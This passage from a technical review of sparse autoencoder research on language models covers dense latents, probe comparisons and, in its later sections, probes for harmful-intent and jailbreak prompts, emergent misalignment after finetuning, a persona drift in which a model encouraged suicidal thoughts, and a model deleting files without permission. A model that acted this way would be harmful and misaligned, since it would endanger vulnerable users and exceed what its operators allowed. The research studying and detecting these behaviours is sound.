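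x̂ = UVx + Dz + b

V reduces the activation's 2,304 numbers to 24 weighted sums, and U maps these back to a vector of 2,304 numbers. Because the map is linear, all 24 sums can be non-zero on every token. The sparse code z then only has to reconstruct the part of the activation that this linear map misses. The team tried this with BatchTopK and Matryoshka SAEs.

The channel reduced the number of dense latents by up to 84%. Dense latents use up the sparsity budget and the channel does not, so training should move frequent directions into the channel even if a latent could represent them well. The reduction therefore shows where the dense content is, but not that the dense latents were uninterpretable.

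The remaining latents provide better evidence of a benefit. At the same sparsity, both designs improved on sparse probing, where a classifier sees only a few latents, and on targeted probe perturbation, which checks whether switching off the latents chosen for one class affects only that class's probe. *ReSAE* (2026) reports a similar gain from subtracting part of the activation in a different way, so that latents describe what the model does rather than what it passively transmits. On Gemma 2 9B, the explained variance fell, but the probing score for the best single latent rose from 0.786 to 0.840. The results on targeted perturbation were mixed.

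### Importance and interpretability

Deng and colleagues then edited the model's activations to remove the content that the channel had absorbed, which multiplied the model's next-token loss by 7.5. Removing the top 24 principal components, which span almost the same subspace, multiplied the loss by 2.8, and removing the 787 sparse latents most closely aligned with the absorbed content multiplied it by 2.9.

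The factor of 7.5 is surprisingly large. Delisle and Tan measured a loss of about 3.0 nats per token for the same model on Wikipedia text. If Deng's team started from a similar baseline, the removal raised the loss to more than 22 nats. That is far worse than the 12.5 nats a model would get by assigning equal probability to each of the roughly 256,000 tokens in Gemma's vocabulary. Losing information alone would not make a well-calibrated model confidently wrong, so the removal probably also pushed the activations into a region that later layers were not trained on.

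This makes it hard to interpret the loss as a measure of how much information the channel carries. Part of the removed content could be a constant that carries no information about the text but that later layers still depend on. Small differences between subspaces also matter when activations are very large. If a component has length 1,000, removing a direction tilted three degrees from it leaves 52 units behind. This might explain why two nearly identical subspaces gave such different results.

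The topic test is more informative about content. Deng and colleagues classified questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many academic subjects, by topic. Accuracy fell from 98.7% to chance when they removed the absorbed content, but stayed almost unchanged when they removed 2,048 sparse latents aligned with topic. They conclude that the dictionary encodes this content redundantly. This is a failure for someone who wants to switch off a topic, because removing even 2,048 latents doesn't do it. The latents may still detect topics, since redundant latents can each carry the information.

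The channel is not easy to interpret either. For any invertible 24 × 24 matrix R,

UVx = (UR)(R⁻¹V)x

so very different sets of 24 numbers give exactly the same output. Training determines the subspace but not its axes, and a single number in the channel has no meaning of its own. A researcher could train probes inside the subspace, but only for concepts with labels. If the position and content-word latents that Sun's team found move into the channel, the remaining dictionary becomes cleaner but the researcher loses two readable latents.

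These results show that standard SAEs code the dense content inefficiently. Deng and colleagues hypothesize that this content is inherently unsuited to sparse coding, but the results don't establish that. Two opposite latents are enough to code any single line exactly, so the inefficiency could also be a failure of training.

### Endless codes for one line

Delisle and Tan show how such a failure can arise. In the middle layers of the models they studied, the first principal component (PC1) contains most of the variance because of massive activations. Suppose an activation is 10 units long and points exactly along PC1, whose direction is v. One latent with direction v and strength 10 reconstructs it. So do two latents that lean away from v in opposite directions:

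10v = 8.33(0.6v + 0.8u) + 8.33(0.6v − 0.8u)

Here u is any direction perpendicular to v. The parts along u cancel, and both latents have length one, as the decoder requires. Changing u or the angle gives infinitely many other exact codes. TopK limits only the number of active latents, so all of these codes have zero loss when k is at least 2.

Two training runs that use perpendicular choices of u produce latents with a cosine similarity of 0.36. Delisle and Tan count latents from different runs as matching if their cosine similarity is at least 0.7, so none of these would match, although both runs reconstruct the activation perfectly.

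The same example shows why these latents look important. If a researcher deletes one member of the pair, the reconstruction becomes 5v plus or minus 6.67u, which loses half of the component along v and adds a large error along u, a direction the original activation did not contain. The error is larger for latents that lean further from v. If each has only a tenth of its length along v, both need a strength of 50, and deleting one produces a squared error of 2,500, compared with 100 for deleting both.

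Real dictionaries appear to behave this way. In each of the ten models, between 38 and 106 latents, about 1% of all active latents, together reconstructed PC1. At most 2.6% of these latents had a match in another run. In GPT-2, they made up most of the latents whose removal did the most damage to the model's predictions, which is why 47 of the top 50 had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 random latents. To test why removing the top latents did so much damage, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each one's contribution that is perpendicular to PC1. This left the reconstruction of PC1 intact but still caused 88–100% of the original damage in four models. Most of the latents' apparent importance therefore came from breaking the cancellation.

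An L1 penalty removes most of the instability. In the example, the single latent has a total strength of 10 and the pair has 16.7, so a penalty on strength favors the single latent. Adding a small L1 term to TopK in GPT-2 raised the share of top-50 latents with a match from 6.4% to 94.9% and barely changed sparsity or reconstruction. SAEs with an ordinary ReLU and an L1 penalty reached at least 95% in all eight models tested.

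However, the L1 term spread the line across many latents rather than capturing it in one. The number of latents partly aligned with PC1 rose from 65 to about 1,300 per run. The share of them with a match rose from 3% to 72%, so the code became more reproducible.

### What a high score can hide

If PC1 holds a share w of the variance, the unexplained share of the total is

w × (unexplained share of PC1) + (1 − w) × (unexplained share of the rest)

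SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the left-hand term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1 holds 99.89% of the variance, leaving 0.11% for the other components. An SAE that misses 33% of this remaining variance therefore misses about 0.04% of the total, which gives the reported score of 99.96%.

In Qwen, a dense variable that made up 5% of the variance outside PC1 would account for less than 0.006% of the total variance, so losing it completely would hardly change the score.

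How much this matters for a public dictionary depends on how its designers prepared the activations. For each dictionary, Delisle and Tan took the share of variance outside PC1 that it left unexplained and divided it by the share of total variance it left unexplained. The median ratio was 2.1 for Gemma Scope 2 but only 1.02–1.05 for the earlier Gemma Scope, Llama Scope and OpenAI's GPT-2 dictionaries. OpenAI's SAEs rescale every activation before encoding it, which prevents a few enormous values from dominating. For Qwen Scope, the median ratio was 98.8 on all tokens but fell to about 1.03 when Delisle and Tan excluded the 0.8% of activations with the most extreme sizes.

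### Bypassing the first principal component

To fix both problems, Delisle and Tan compute PC1 in advance, subtract each activation's component along it, and train the SAE on what remains. When they insert the reconstruction into the language model, they add the exact component back. This bypass is a dense channel like the one Deng's team used, but it is much smaller, with a rank of one, and the variance of the data fixes its direction before training.

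The table compares SAEs with and without the bypass. "Matched" is the share of the 50 most important latents that recur in another run.

| Model | Variance on PC1 | Total unexplained | Unexplained outside PC1: standard → bypass | Matched: standard → bypass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 96.9% | 0.44% | 14.1% → 13.7% | 5.5% → 73% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 96.7% | 0.83% | 25.5% → 24.3% | 39.5% → 94.5% |
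| Qwen-2.5-7B | 99.9% | 0.04% | 33.0% → 21.8% | 6% → 99.5% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 77.6% | 4.7% | 20.8% → 20.6% | 87% → 93.5% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 69.3% | 6.7% | 21.7% → 21.5% | 92% → 94.5% |

The bypass improved reconstruction most in Qwen, where it also cut by 44% the damage from inserting the SAE into the model. Part of the gain comes from freeing latents for other uses. On tokens with massive activations, standard SAEs for GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B and Qwen used about 63 of their 64 active latents on directions partly aligned with PC1. The bypass also adds a 65th number to the code, but SAEs with 63 active latents plus the PC1 coefficient kept 68–99% of the improvement in the four models where the researchers checked this.

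The effect is weak in the Gemma models, where PC1 holds less of the variance and the most important latents already recur across runs. The dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B contained two latents pointing almost exactly along PC1, and such latents recurred in every run. This agrees with Sun's finding that one pair of opposite latents reconstructs most of PC1 in the same model. Most of the detailed work on dense latents uses Gemma 2, so the instability in GPT-2 and Qwen is not a good reason to dismiss that work.

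An existing dictionary doesn't need retraining if the goal is only to find stable, important latents. Excluding every latent even slightly aligned with PC1 from the ranking raised the match rate to at least 77.5% in all the models. It also made the ranking more useful for interventions. The researchers picked five latents from the top 50 and copied their values between sentences with singular and plural subjects to try to switch the model's preferred verb between "is" and "are". This never worked in GPT-2, Pythia-1.4B or Qwen with the original ranking, but it worked in 9%, 32% and 4% of cases, respectively, with the filtered one. In Gemma 2 2B, the success rate was about 65% with either ranking.

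The bypass made almost no difference to finding labelled concepts. The accuracy of classifiers using 20 latents changed by less than one percentage point on average across four sentiment, emotion and news-topic tasks. In Gemma 2 2B, it rose from 80.5% to 80.8%. The improvement in sparse probing that Deng and colleagues found in that model therefore probably came from the other directions in their channel, although the two teams may have used different tasks.

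### An attention sink or a concept?

PC1's importance to the model doesn't make it a dense concept. Massive activations help create attention sinks, which are tokens, often the first in the text, that receive a large share of attention regardless of their meaning. An attention head distributes a fixed total of attention, and a sink harmlessly absorbs the excess.

Delisle and Tan tested whether PC1 carries information about the text by replacing its value in two ways. In one test, every token received the overall average. In the other, each token received the average for its position, which requires no knowledge of what the text says. The model's losses were:

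| Model | Original | Overall average | Average for the position |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 3.93 | 4.73 | 3.93 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 2.60 | 4.61 | 2.60 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 3.00 | 3.19 | 3.01 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 2.58 | 8.44 | 4.44 |

In GPT-2, Llama and Gemma, later layers need the right value at each position, but that value contains almost no information about the particular text. Qwen is different, perhaps because its massive activations also occur at positions that vary between texts.

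Probing results support this interpretation. On the sentiment, emotion and topic tasks, classifiers trained on activations without PC1 did as well as those trained on full activations, scoring about 86% in Gemma 2 2B. A classifier trained only on PC1 scored about 40%, compared with roughly 35% for guessing.

The results for position are less clear. In Gemma 2 2B, a linear regression on the full activation explained 96% of the variance in the logarithm of a token's position, compared with 79% without PC1. In Pythia-1.4B, removing PC1 made almost no difference. PC1 alone explained about 20% in both models, no more than the best of a set of random directions. PC1 may help the regression mainly by identifying the first token, which has the most extreme value on a logarithmic scale. Discarding a direction that mostly serves another purpose can therefore remove some information about a dense concept.

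Outside the first principal component, the activations do not look mainly low-rank. In Gemma 2 2B, the next 64 principal components capture 48% of the remaining variance, while an SAE with 64 active latents captures 79%. The remaining variance could still include a substantial dense component, but a sparse code describes most of that variance better than a fixed set of dense directions does.

The drop in topic classification that Deng and colleagues found is harder to attribute to attention sinks. Removing PC1 from Gemma 2 2B barely affects classifiers for news topics, so if their 24-dimensional channel contains topic information, most of it must lie in directions other than PC1, and their result would concern a dense concept. But a classifier trained on intact activations can also fail because the removal shifts its input, even if the topic is still recoverable. Training a new classifier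 on the reduced activations, as Delisle and Tan did for PC1, would distinguish these explanations. If the new classifier also performed at chance, the topic information would have been in the removed dimensions.

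## Comparisons with supervised probes on labelled concepts

Researchers who start from a labelled concept do not need to recognize its latents by inspection. They train one classifier on the model's activations and another on the SAE's latents, then compare how well each predicts the labels. The classifier trained on activations usually does better, but the concept's density is only one of several possible reasons.

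### Harmful intent in chat prompts

In the project where they tested the frequency penalty, Smith and colleagues also tried to detect prompts from users who want help causing harm. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 1,014 similar prompts and 3,850 unfamiliar ones. Some harmful prompts included a jailbreak, which is wording meant to get past a model's refusals. Some harmless prompts contained alarming text but only asked the model to do an innocent task with it, such as counting the words. The unfamiliar prompts came from other sources and used other jailbreaks and innocent tasks, so a probe that had learned quirks of the training data would do badly on them.

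A linear probe on layer 20 of the chat version of Gemma 2 9B separated harmful from harmless prompts almost perfectly. Its AUC, the chance that it scores a random harmful prompt above a random harmless one, was 1.0 on test prompts similar to the training prompts and 0.999 on unfamiliar ones. The best single latent could not fit even the training prompts. Five latents performed nearly as well as the probe, and about 20 separated the training prompts and similar test prompts almost perfectly, but these small groups did clearly worse than the probe on unfamiliar prompts. The team had expected them to do better there, because a few meaningful latents should have less opportunity than a dense probe to pick up accidental patterns.

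The SAEs' training data may have contributed to the gap with the dense probe. The original SAEs for the chat model were trained only on pretraining text formatted as user prompts, without the model's replies. Fine-tuning them on real chats closed about half the gap. Training new SAEs on chats alone worked about as well, and adding the harmful-intent prompts to the training data made no significant difference.

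Training on chats, where harmful intent is more common than in web text, improved the results. This suggests that the original SAEs had seen too little harmful intent, although chats differ from web text in many other ways. If harmful intent were too common for a sparse code, training on text with more of it should not have helped.

Smith and colleagues also trained linear probes on the SAE's reconstruction x̂. These probes had an AUC 0.002 lower than probes on the original activations for similar prompts and 0.048 lower for unfamiliar ones. On unfamiliar prompts, this meant misranking about one pair in 20 instead of about one in 1,000. With a fine-tuned SAE, the drop on unfamiliar prompts was 0.039.

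They conclude that the SAE discards relevant information. This is the most likely explanation, but the probe trained on x̂ might instead have learned a different direction that worked equally well in training. Training another probe on reconstructions of the unfamiliar prompts would show whether they still contain the information.

The comparison is slightly unfair to SAEs, because the team had used them to clean the data. One of the best latents for separating harmful from harmless prompts detected question marks, which appeared only in the harmless set. Without this cleaning, the linear probe would probably have relied on the same difference and done worse on unfamiliar prompts.

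### A wider range of concepts

In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes on SAE latents with probes on activations across 113 yes/no tasks, such as recognizing basketball players' names or judging whether one sentence follows from another. They expected the activation probes to do better when labelled data were plentiful, because an SAE loses some information. Under harder conditions, they thought a small set of meaningful latents might make the right answer easier to find.

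They therefore reduced the training set to as few as two examples, made one class as rare as 5%, flipped up to half of the labels, or changed the test prompts, for example by translating them. For the first two conditions, they used validation data to choose a method for each task, and measured how much adding SAE probes to the five standard methods improved results. The SAE probes did not meaningfully improve average performance in any condition, and often did worse on changed prompts.

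An earlier Anthropic study of biology-related misuse had found a slight advantage for SAEs, using classifiers that took each latent's highest value across the prompt. When Kantamneni and colleagues did the same, SAE probes won on 19.6% of tasks, up from 2.2%. However, the standard probes in that comparison used only the last token. Adding a baseline that learns how much weight to give each token cut the SAE win rate to 8.7%. In a post about the project, Kantamneni and Engels write that SAEs repeatedly looked promising until the team worked hard on a baseline, and then the advantage disappeared.

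Other studies report better results for SAEs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that these studies differ from the negative ones in how they combined tokens, but also in their latents, classifiers and baselines, so the two sets of results need not contradict each other. It warns against attributing the whole disagreement to how tokens were combined.

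Newer SAEs have not done much better in these comparisons. Kantamneni and colleagues tested eight designs and found no statistically significant improvement over time. *Shaped SAEs* (2026) introduces a design that beat earlier SAEs on SAEBench's probing tasks but was only marginally better on the 113 tasks.

Most of these tasks test SAE quality in general, not how SAEs handle dense concepts. For example, basketball players are rare in ordinary text, so density cannot explain a failure to detect them. Two of the latents are more informative about how dictionaries divide concepts.

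The first latent fires on the phrase "living room". It detected the phrase almost perfectly in English (AUC 0.99), but its AUC fell to 0.64 when the researchers translated the prompts into French, and it did not fire on the French phrase at all. Even a rare concept can therefore split by language.

The second concerns grammaticality, which is a dense yes/no variable because most published sentences are grammatical. The best latent for it fires on ungrammatical text. This matches the earlier calculation, which predicted that when a variable is usually true, the bias would represent the common value and a latent would represent the exceptions.

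The grammar latent had an AUC of only 0.76, partly because many labels were wrong. In a sample, the majority vote of three language models disagreed with 25% of the labels. On the examples the models judged mislabelled, the latent was more accurate than logistic regression on the activations or a probe on 128 latents. One such latent is weak evidence for the calculation, but it shows how a search for a "grammatical" latent could fail even though the dictionary contains the distinction.

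### Part of speech as the label

Part of speech is a more direct test because every word has one. Bondielli, Passaro and colleagues (2026), in *Parts-of-Speech as Emergent Categories in SAE Latent Space*, used a corpus of about 250,000 English tokens in which each word has one of 17 tags. They trained classifiers on three representations from Llama-3-8B, with these results:

| Input to the classifier | Accuracy | F1, averaged over tags |
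|---|---|---|
| Activations at layer 30 | 0.92 | 0.84 |
| SAE latents at layer 30 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Token embeddings | 0.88 | 0.78 |

The SAE latents preserve most of the information, and the classifier on latents used only about an eighth as many inputs as the one on activations. However, it was no more accurate than a classifier on token embeddings, which are the vectors before the first layer and contain nothing about the surrounding words. By layer 30, the model has combined each word with its context, which makes the classifier on activations four percentage points more accurate than the one on embeddings.

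The errors also suggest that the latents lose some context. Latents associated with verbs tended to fire on nouns with the same spelling, as in "to drink" and "the drink". Even with equal averages, the two classifiers may have relied on different information and made different mistakes.

Bondielli and colleagues gave each word a random tag and retrained the classifier to check whether it had simply memorized words. Accuracy fell to 0.54, so memorization cannot explain the whole result. But the classifier could still have relied on more general information about words, such as their endings, which an embedding can contain without any context.

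No tag corresponded to a single latent. For each tag, the researchers ranked latents by their weight in a classifier for that tag, then counted how many of the top latents it took for 95% of the tag's words to activate at least one. It took 4 latents for coordinating conjunctions such as "and", 34 for nouns, and 81 for adjectives. Together, the groups for all the tags contained 498 different latents. Replacing a random half of these with other latents reduced accuracy from 0.87 to 0.69, so the choice of latents matters.

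The small number of noun latents is evidence against the most extreme form of splitting, in which each latent stands for one word. English has far too many nouns for 34 such latents to cover 95% of noun occurrences, so some of the latents must be fairly general. This fits Sun and colleagues' finding that some dense latents in Gemma track broad word classes.

However, the groups are not specific to their tags. On a typical noun in the test data, latents from nearly three of the 17 groups were active. In short artificial sentences, the groups detected 94% of the tags they should have, but only 19% of their detections were correct.

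Some false detections came from selected latents that fired on whichever word came first. When the researchers put "1." in front of a sentence, these activations moved from the pronoun "I" to the number. A latent can therefore appear to represent one dense variable when it tracks a correlated one instead.

The study covers one model and one family of SAEs, but the groups contained a similar total number of latents at layers 2 and 15. The dictionary represents part of speech with groups of overlapping latents, and it apparently loses some of the information that context adds.

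### Why sparsity can favor a cue over a behavior

A concept can also be hard to capture because it varies in too many ways. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, study this possibility for reasoning. A model's written reasoning often contains a recurring word such as "wait", while its steps and phrasing differ from one problem to the next. They represent an activation during reasoning as

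h = av₁ + bg

Here v₁ is the direction of the recurring cue, which always has strength a. The vector g is the rest of the reasoning signal. It follows an isotropic Gaussian distribution over k − 1 dimensions perpendicular to v₁, and its average squared length is 1.

Ma and colleagues assume that the dictionary already contains the correct k perpendicular directions. Any loss must then come from sparsity, not from badly learned latents. The code z, whose entries can be negative here, minimizes

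‖h − Wz‖² + λ‖z‖₁

where the columns of W are the k directions. Because these are perpendicular, the best code treats each one separately. It moves every coefficient towards zero by λ/2, and any coefficient smaller than λ/2 becomes zero. The cue keeps a strength of a − λ/2 if a is large enough. The remaining signal is spread over k − 1 coefficients with a standard deviation of b/√(k − 1), so as k grows, most of them fall below the threshold.

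The theorem bounds how much of this signal survives. On average, its squared length in the code is at most

b² · √(2/π) · e^(−u²/2) / u, with u = λ√(k − 1) / (2b)

The quantity u is the threshold divided by the standard deviation of one coefficient. Suppose a and b are both 1 and λ is 0.5. If the varying signal has 16 dimensions, u is 1 and the code can keep up to 48% of its squared length. If it has 100 dimensions, u is 2.5 and the code can keep up to 1.4%. The cue's strength is 0.75 in both cases.

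Within reasoning text, the cue is always present and the code keeps it. The other coefficients are also almost never zero, but the code drops most of them because each is small. Whether the code keeps a direction depends on how strong the signal is along it, not how often the signal is present, so the result does not show that sparsity works against dense variables. The mechanism also differs from absorption, because no specific latent takes over from a general one.

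The theorem depends heavily on the assumption that the signal varies equally in all directions. If some reasoning steps are common, a real SAE could learn a latent for each of them and capture several dimensions at once. The theorem rules this out by fixing the dictionary and assuming that no combination of directions is more common than any other.

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for TopK codes. If K latents can be active, the expected share of the varying signal that they capture is at most

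K/(k − 1) · (2 ln(2(k − 1)) + 2)

This bound is often loose. With 64 active latents and 1,000 dimensions, it exceeds 100%, so it places no limit on what the code can keep. Even if the signal filled 4,096 dimensions, the code could keep up to 31% under this bound.

### Testing "reasoning" latents

Ma and colleagues then tested real dictionaries for six models, across 22 combinations of model, layer and reasoning dataset. For each combination, they took the 100 latents whose peak activations differed most between written reasoning and ordinary web text. Many researchers would call these latents reasoning features.

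The first test inserted a few of the words or phrases most associated with a latent into ordinary text. Between 45% and 90% of the latents became significantly more active, though some of these effects were small. In the main experiments, on Gemma 3 models and a reasoning model based on Llama, between 23% and 66% of latents showed a large effect. Each latent's result came from the most effective of several insertion methods, which makes a positive result more likely.

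For up to 20 of the remaining latents in each main experiment, Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each latent detects and looked for counterexamples. It wrote non-reasoning text meant to activate the latent, and it paraphrased reasoning that had activated the latent, trying to keep the meaning while reducing the activation to nearly zero. It had up to ten rounds to find three examples of each kind. None of the 248 latents tested met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. Many responded to phrases such as "Let's break down" or to the formal style of textbook problems.

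This is good evidence that a large difference in a latent's activation between two sets of text is not enough to call it a reasoning feature. It is weaker evidence that SAEs miss reasoning, because a thorough search can find a few mistakes by almost any classifier. Running the same tests on a linear probe for reasoning would show how hard the tests are to pass.

Ma and colleagues' selection method could also miss a dense signal. They compared each latent's highest activation in a 64-token excerpt, so a latent that stays moderately active throughout reasoning could look unremarkable if it occasionally reaches the same peak in ordinary text. They also acknowledge that many latents together could represent reasoning even if none does alone.

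In a small additional experiment, they strongly amplified three of the latents in Gemma 3 12B. None improved accuracy on competition mathematics or graduate-level science questions, and one reduced accuracy on the science questions from 37.9% to 13.6%. They do not treat this as a reliable test of what a latent represents, because forcing a model to repeat a cue word can make its answers better or worse.

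### Possible reasons for the gap

If the dictionary split a dense concept across several latents, that can explain why no single latent works well, as with part of speech. But if those latents add up to the right reconstruction, a linear probe on that reconstruction should do as well as one on the activations. Absorption also leaves the reconstruction intact, so neither splitting nor absorption can easily explain why the harmful-intent probe did worse on reconstructions of unfamiliar prompts.

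*Representational Change Under Self-Consuming Training* (2026) gives a mathematical reason to treat these two problems separately. As in Deng and colleagues' dense channel, rotating the latents of a linear autoencoder leaves every reconstruction unchanged. A probe on all the latents still has the same information, but a concept that had its own latent can now be spread over several. Sparsity rules out many of these rotations, because most would make more latents active.

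A second explanation is that the model never represents the labelled concept as a single variable. Smith and colleagues suggest that "harmful intent" may combine many simpler concepts and depend on the labellers' values. An ideal SAE would then represent the simpler concepts, and no small group of latents would match the label. The linear probe's success on unfamiliar prompts makes a purely arbitrary mixture less likely, but it does not show that the model has one variable for harmful intent, because a weighted sum of many variables is also a single direction.

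The third explanation is that labels give a probe an advantage whatever the concept is. A linear probe can use any direction in the activations, while a probe on latents can only use what the SAE learned without labels. Linear probes beat SAEs in Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's synthetic benchmark, reaching an average AUC of 0.9999. Every feature in that benchmark had a single direction and almost all were sparse, so neither vague concepts nor density can explain most of the gap.

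The SAE's objective may make this worse. As *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) points out, squared error does not measure whether a label remains predictable, so training an SAE to minimize it does little to preserve a concept that is easy to read but weak. Chanin and colleagues suspect that hedging is another major cause.

For harmful intent, the third explanation fits the evidence best, probably together with the second. The SAE lost some information that labels would have shown to be useful, and more relevant training data helped. Density probably matters more for part of speech, where information is spread over broad, overlapping groups of latents. Researchers could test the effect of density directly by measuring how common the concept in each of the 113 tasks is in the SAE's training text and checking whether the gap grows with frequency.

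Single-latent scores alone would not be enough for such a test. In Kantamneni and colleagues' data, a latent for strings of numbers identified headlines from the Obama administration with an AUC of 0.78. The scores of random dictionaries in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* are another reason for this caution.

### Finding concepts without labels

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that these comparisons use SAEs for the wrong task. They distinguish between acting on known concepts and discovering unknown ones. Detecting harmful intent is the first kind of task, because the researcher already has the concept and can label examples. They accept that probes are usually better for such tasks, and cite a separate test of 500 concepts in which four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model, detected concepts better than an SAE did.

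A probe, however, cannot find concepts that nobody thought to label. Peng and colleagues describe a study of news headlines that used an SAE to find concepts that might predict how many readers engage with a headline. These concepts were more often statistically significant than those from other methods, and people rated them more helpful. In another study, latents showed that a language model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the second line of a poem.

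An unreliable latent does less harm when researchers use it to generate hypotheses than when they use it as a detector, where every missed example is an error. A latent that misses half of all surprising headlines can still lead researchers to the idea that surprise matters. They can then label headlines for surprise and test the idea without using the latent again.

The probing studies partly support this argument. Latents revealed the question-mark problem in the harmful-intent data and the wrong labels in the grammar data. Kantamneni and colleagues later made similar discoveries by examining the texts that ordinary logistic regression responded to most strongly. Kantamneni and Engels still found the SAE approach considerably easier in practice, and thought the logistic regression method might miss a pattern that was only the second or third most important.

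The case for using SAEs to discover dense variables is mixed. Latents led researchers to character count in Claude 3.5 Haiku, but researchers can use an SAE to discover only concepts that affect its latents in a recognizable way. By inspecting latents, they would miss a variable in the bias or the reconstruction error, and they might see a variable spread over dozens of overlapping latents only as a series of unrelated patterns.

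## Background states that matter for safety

Many of the internal states that matter most for safety change slowly or not at all. A chatbot can keep the same persona for a whole conversation, and it may recognize throughout that the conversation is a test. Finetuning, which is further training on a smaller dataset, can instill a disposition that the model carries into every conversation. Researchers seem more likely to find such a state if it varies somewhere in the data they compare, and its density seems to matter less.

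### Why a constant state needs a comparison

Suppose every activation has the form r + ad, where d is the background state's direction, a is its strength and r is everything else. If a is the same on every token, the average activation is r̄ + ad, where r̄ is the average of r. An SAE's bias can absorb this average, and we can't tell from the data which part of it comes from the state.

Researchers cannot train a useful linear probe for the state either, because every label would be "yes".

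A second set of activations without the state supplies the missing contrast. If everything else averages r̄′ in that set, the difference between the two averages is

ad + (r̄ − r̄′)

The term in brackets contains every other difference between the two sets, so a poor match between them makes the comparison less reliable. The second set could come from other texts, from the same model with a different prompt, or from another model or training checkpoint.

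As with the pirate persona, this contrast only has to be present in the SAE's training data. Web text contains villains, teachers and salespeople, so an SAE trained on it can learn latents for personas that stay constant throughout the conversation a researcher later examines.

### Persona latents and emergent misalignment

Finetuning a chatbot on a narrow set of bad answers, such as insecure code, can make it malicious on unrelated questions, an effect known as emergent misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, looked for its cause inside OpenAI's GPT-4o. They ran the base model (the model before chat training) on pretraining text and trained a TopK SAE with 2.1 million latents on its middle-layer activations. They then applied the same SAE to the chat model before and after finetuning.

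Their test set had 44 questions, such as what the model would do if it ruled the world. They averaged each latent's activation over all tokens except the system message, and ranked the latents by how much the average rose after finetuning. They then steered GPT-4o with each of the top 1,000 latents and kept the ten that most strongly controlled misalignment. Adding these latents' directions made GPT-4o misaligned, and subtracting them made the misaligned models behave better.

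The strongest of the ten is the "toxic persona" latent. In pretraining text, it fires most on quotes from morally questionable characters, and in chats it fires on jailbreaks that ask the model to play a character. The change in its average activation perfectly separated misaligned from aligned models across the synthetic finetuning datasets. Its average activation also rose when only 5% of the finetuning data was bad, even though the resulting models scored 0% on the misalignment test.

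The dictionary captured a disposition that affects a model's answers to all kinds of questions, but split it among several latents. Four of the ten latents concern different kinds of sarcasm, and their directions are similar but not equivalent. Finetuning on obviously bad advice tended to activate sarcasm latents, while finetuning on subtly bad advice tended to activate one for understatement. No finetuned model's pattern of misbehavior matched the effect of any single latent.

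Wang and colleagues describe many of the ten as context features, which encode a property shared by long chunks of a document and fire on tokens with no obvious connection to it. They base this description on the passages from web text and a public chat dataset that activate the latents most. This is a good reason to presume the latents are dense within a villain's monologue or a misaligned reply, but the averages do not measure density, since a latent with strength 1 on every token has the same average as one with strength 20 on every twentieth token. In pretraining text as a whole, the latents are probably rare, since 64 active latents out of 2.1 million gives an average density of 0.003%.

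In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found similar changes in four open-weight models. Finetuning amplified latents for jailbreak personas, sarcasm, deception and manipulation, and suppressed those for the assistant's identity. Steering single latents produced misalignment rates of up to 62% in aligned models and returned misaligned models almost to normal. They also searched a million web documents for text related to these latents and found recurring stories about villains and domination. This fits the idea that pretraining text supplies the contrast.

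The method was less informative for finetuning on text written by people. Some of the models that Wang and colleagues trained on such data scored as misaligned, although the toxic persona latent was not very active in them. Many of these models' answers were barely coherent, so this may be a different phenomenon, which the latent would not be expected to track.

OpenAI's team also knew what misbehavior to look for, and they acknowledge that it was easy to reproduce and prominent after a brief finetuning run. In a partly blind version, they ranked latents using only the finetuning data, without the 44 questions. The toxic persona latent and three sarcasm latents still ranked in the top 100, but identifying which latents cause the behavior required a test for that behavior.

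### The assistant persona as an average

Researchers can also create contrast by prompting a model to play different characters. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu and colleagues (2026) did this with three models and obtained 377 to 463 role vectors for each. After subtracting the mean, they found that 4 to 19 principal components, depending on the model, explained 70% of the variance among the roles.

The default assistant lies at one extreme of the first component and near zero on the others, according to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a textbook that summarizes the work. The assistant axis is the difference between the default assistant's vector and the average of the other roles' vectors. It closely matches the first component in the models tested, but may not in every model. Lu and colleagues ran the responses of the chat version of Gemma 2 27B through the base model and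 found nearly identical components. Directions that distinguish personas therefore seem to exist before chat training, which helps explain why an SAE trained on GPT-4o's base model could find persona latents.

In ordinary chats, these components explained between 19.4% and 33.6% of the activation variance across 18,777 assistant responses from a public dataset. These figures measure variance, not density. The default assistant presumably wrote most of the responses, so much of the variance along these directions may come from something other than a change of persona, such as tone or subject.

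The assistant persona is also less constant than it seems. In therapy-like conversations with emotionally vulnerable users, the model's activations can drift away from the assistant end of the axis. In one such conversation, the model eventually encouraged suicidal thoughts. Keeping the activations within a safe range on the axis reduced the problem.

The axis also differs between languages. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) compares the English axis in Qwen3-32B with those for 30 other languages. The cosine similarity averages 0.743 and ranges from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish. Noise is unlikely to explain the low value for Swahili, because two independent Swahili runs agreed at 0.886. An axis computed from English conversations may combine the assistant persona with something specific to English, or the model may represent the persona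 differently in each language.

*Many Are My Names* (2026) connects the two approaches by testing SAE latents against an axis of this kind. The test adds a latent's direction at one layer and measures how far later layers move towards other personas or towards the assistant. A direction that already resembles the axis will produce some movement whatever the latent represents, so a latent could seem to control the persona merely because of this similarity. To estimate this passive effect, the study fits a line to the results for random latents, predicting movement from their similarity to the axis.

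Anthropic uses similar averages, called persona vectors, for individual character traits, obtained by prompting models to act with different personalities and comparing the activations. In experiments described in Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview (2026), adding vectors for "perfectionist", "cautious" or "analytical" made the model deliberate more and take fewer destructive actions, such as deleting files without permission. In transcripts without steering, these vectors were less active just before a destructive action than before a harmless continuation. Caution therefore varied within the model's ordinary work, which provides contrast even without a second model.

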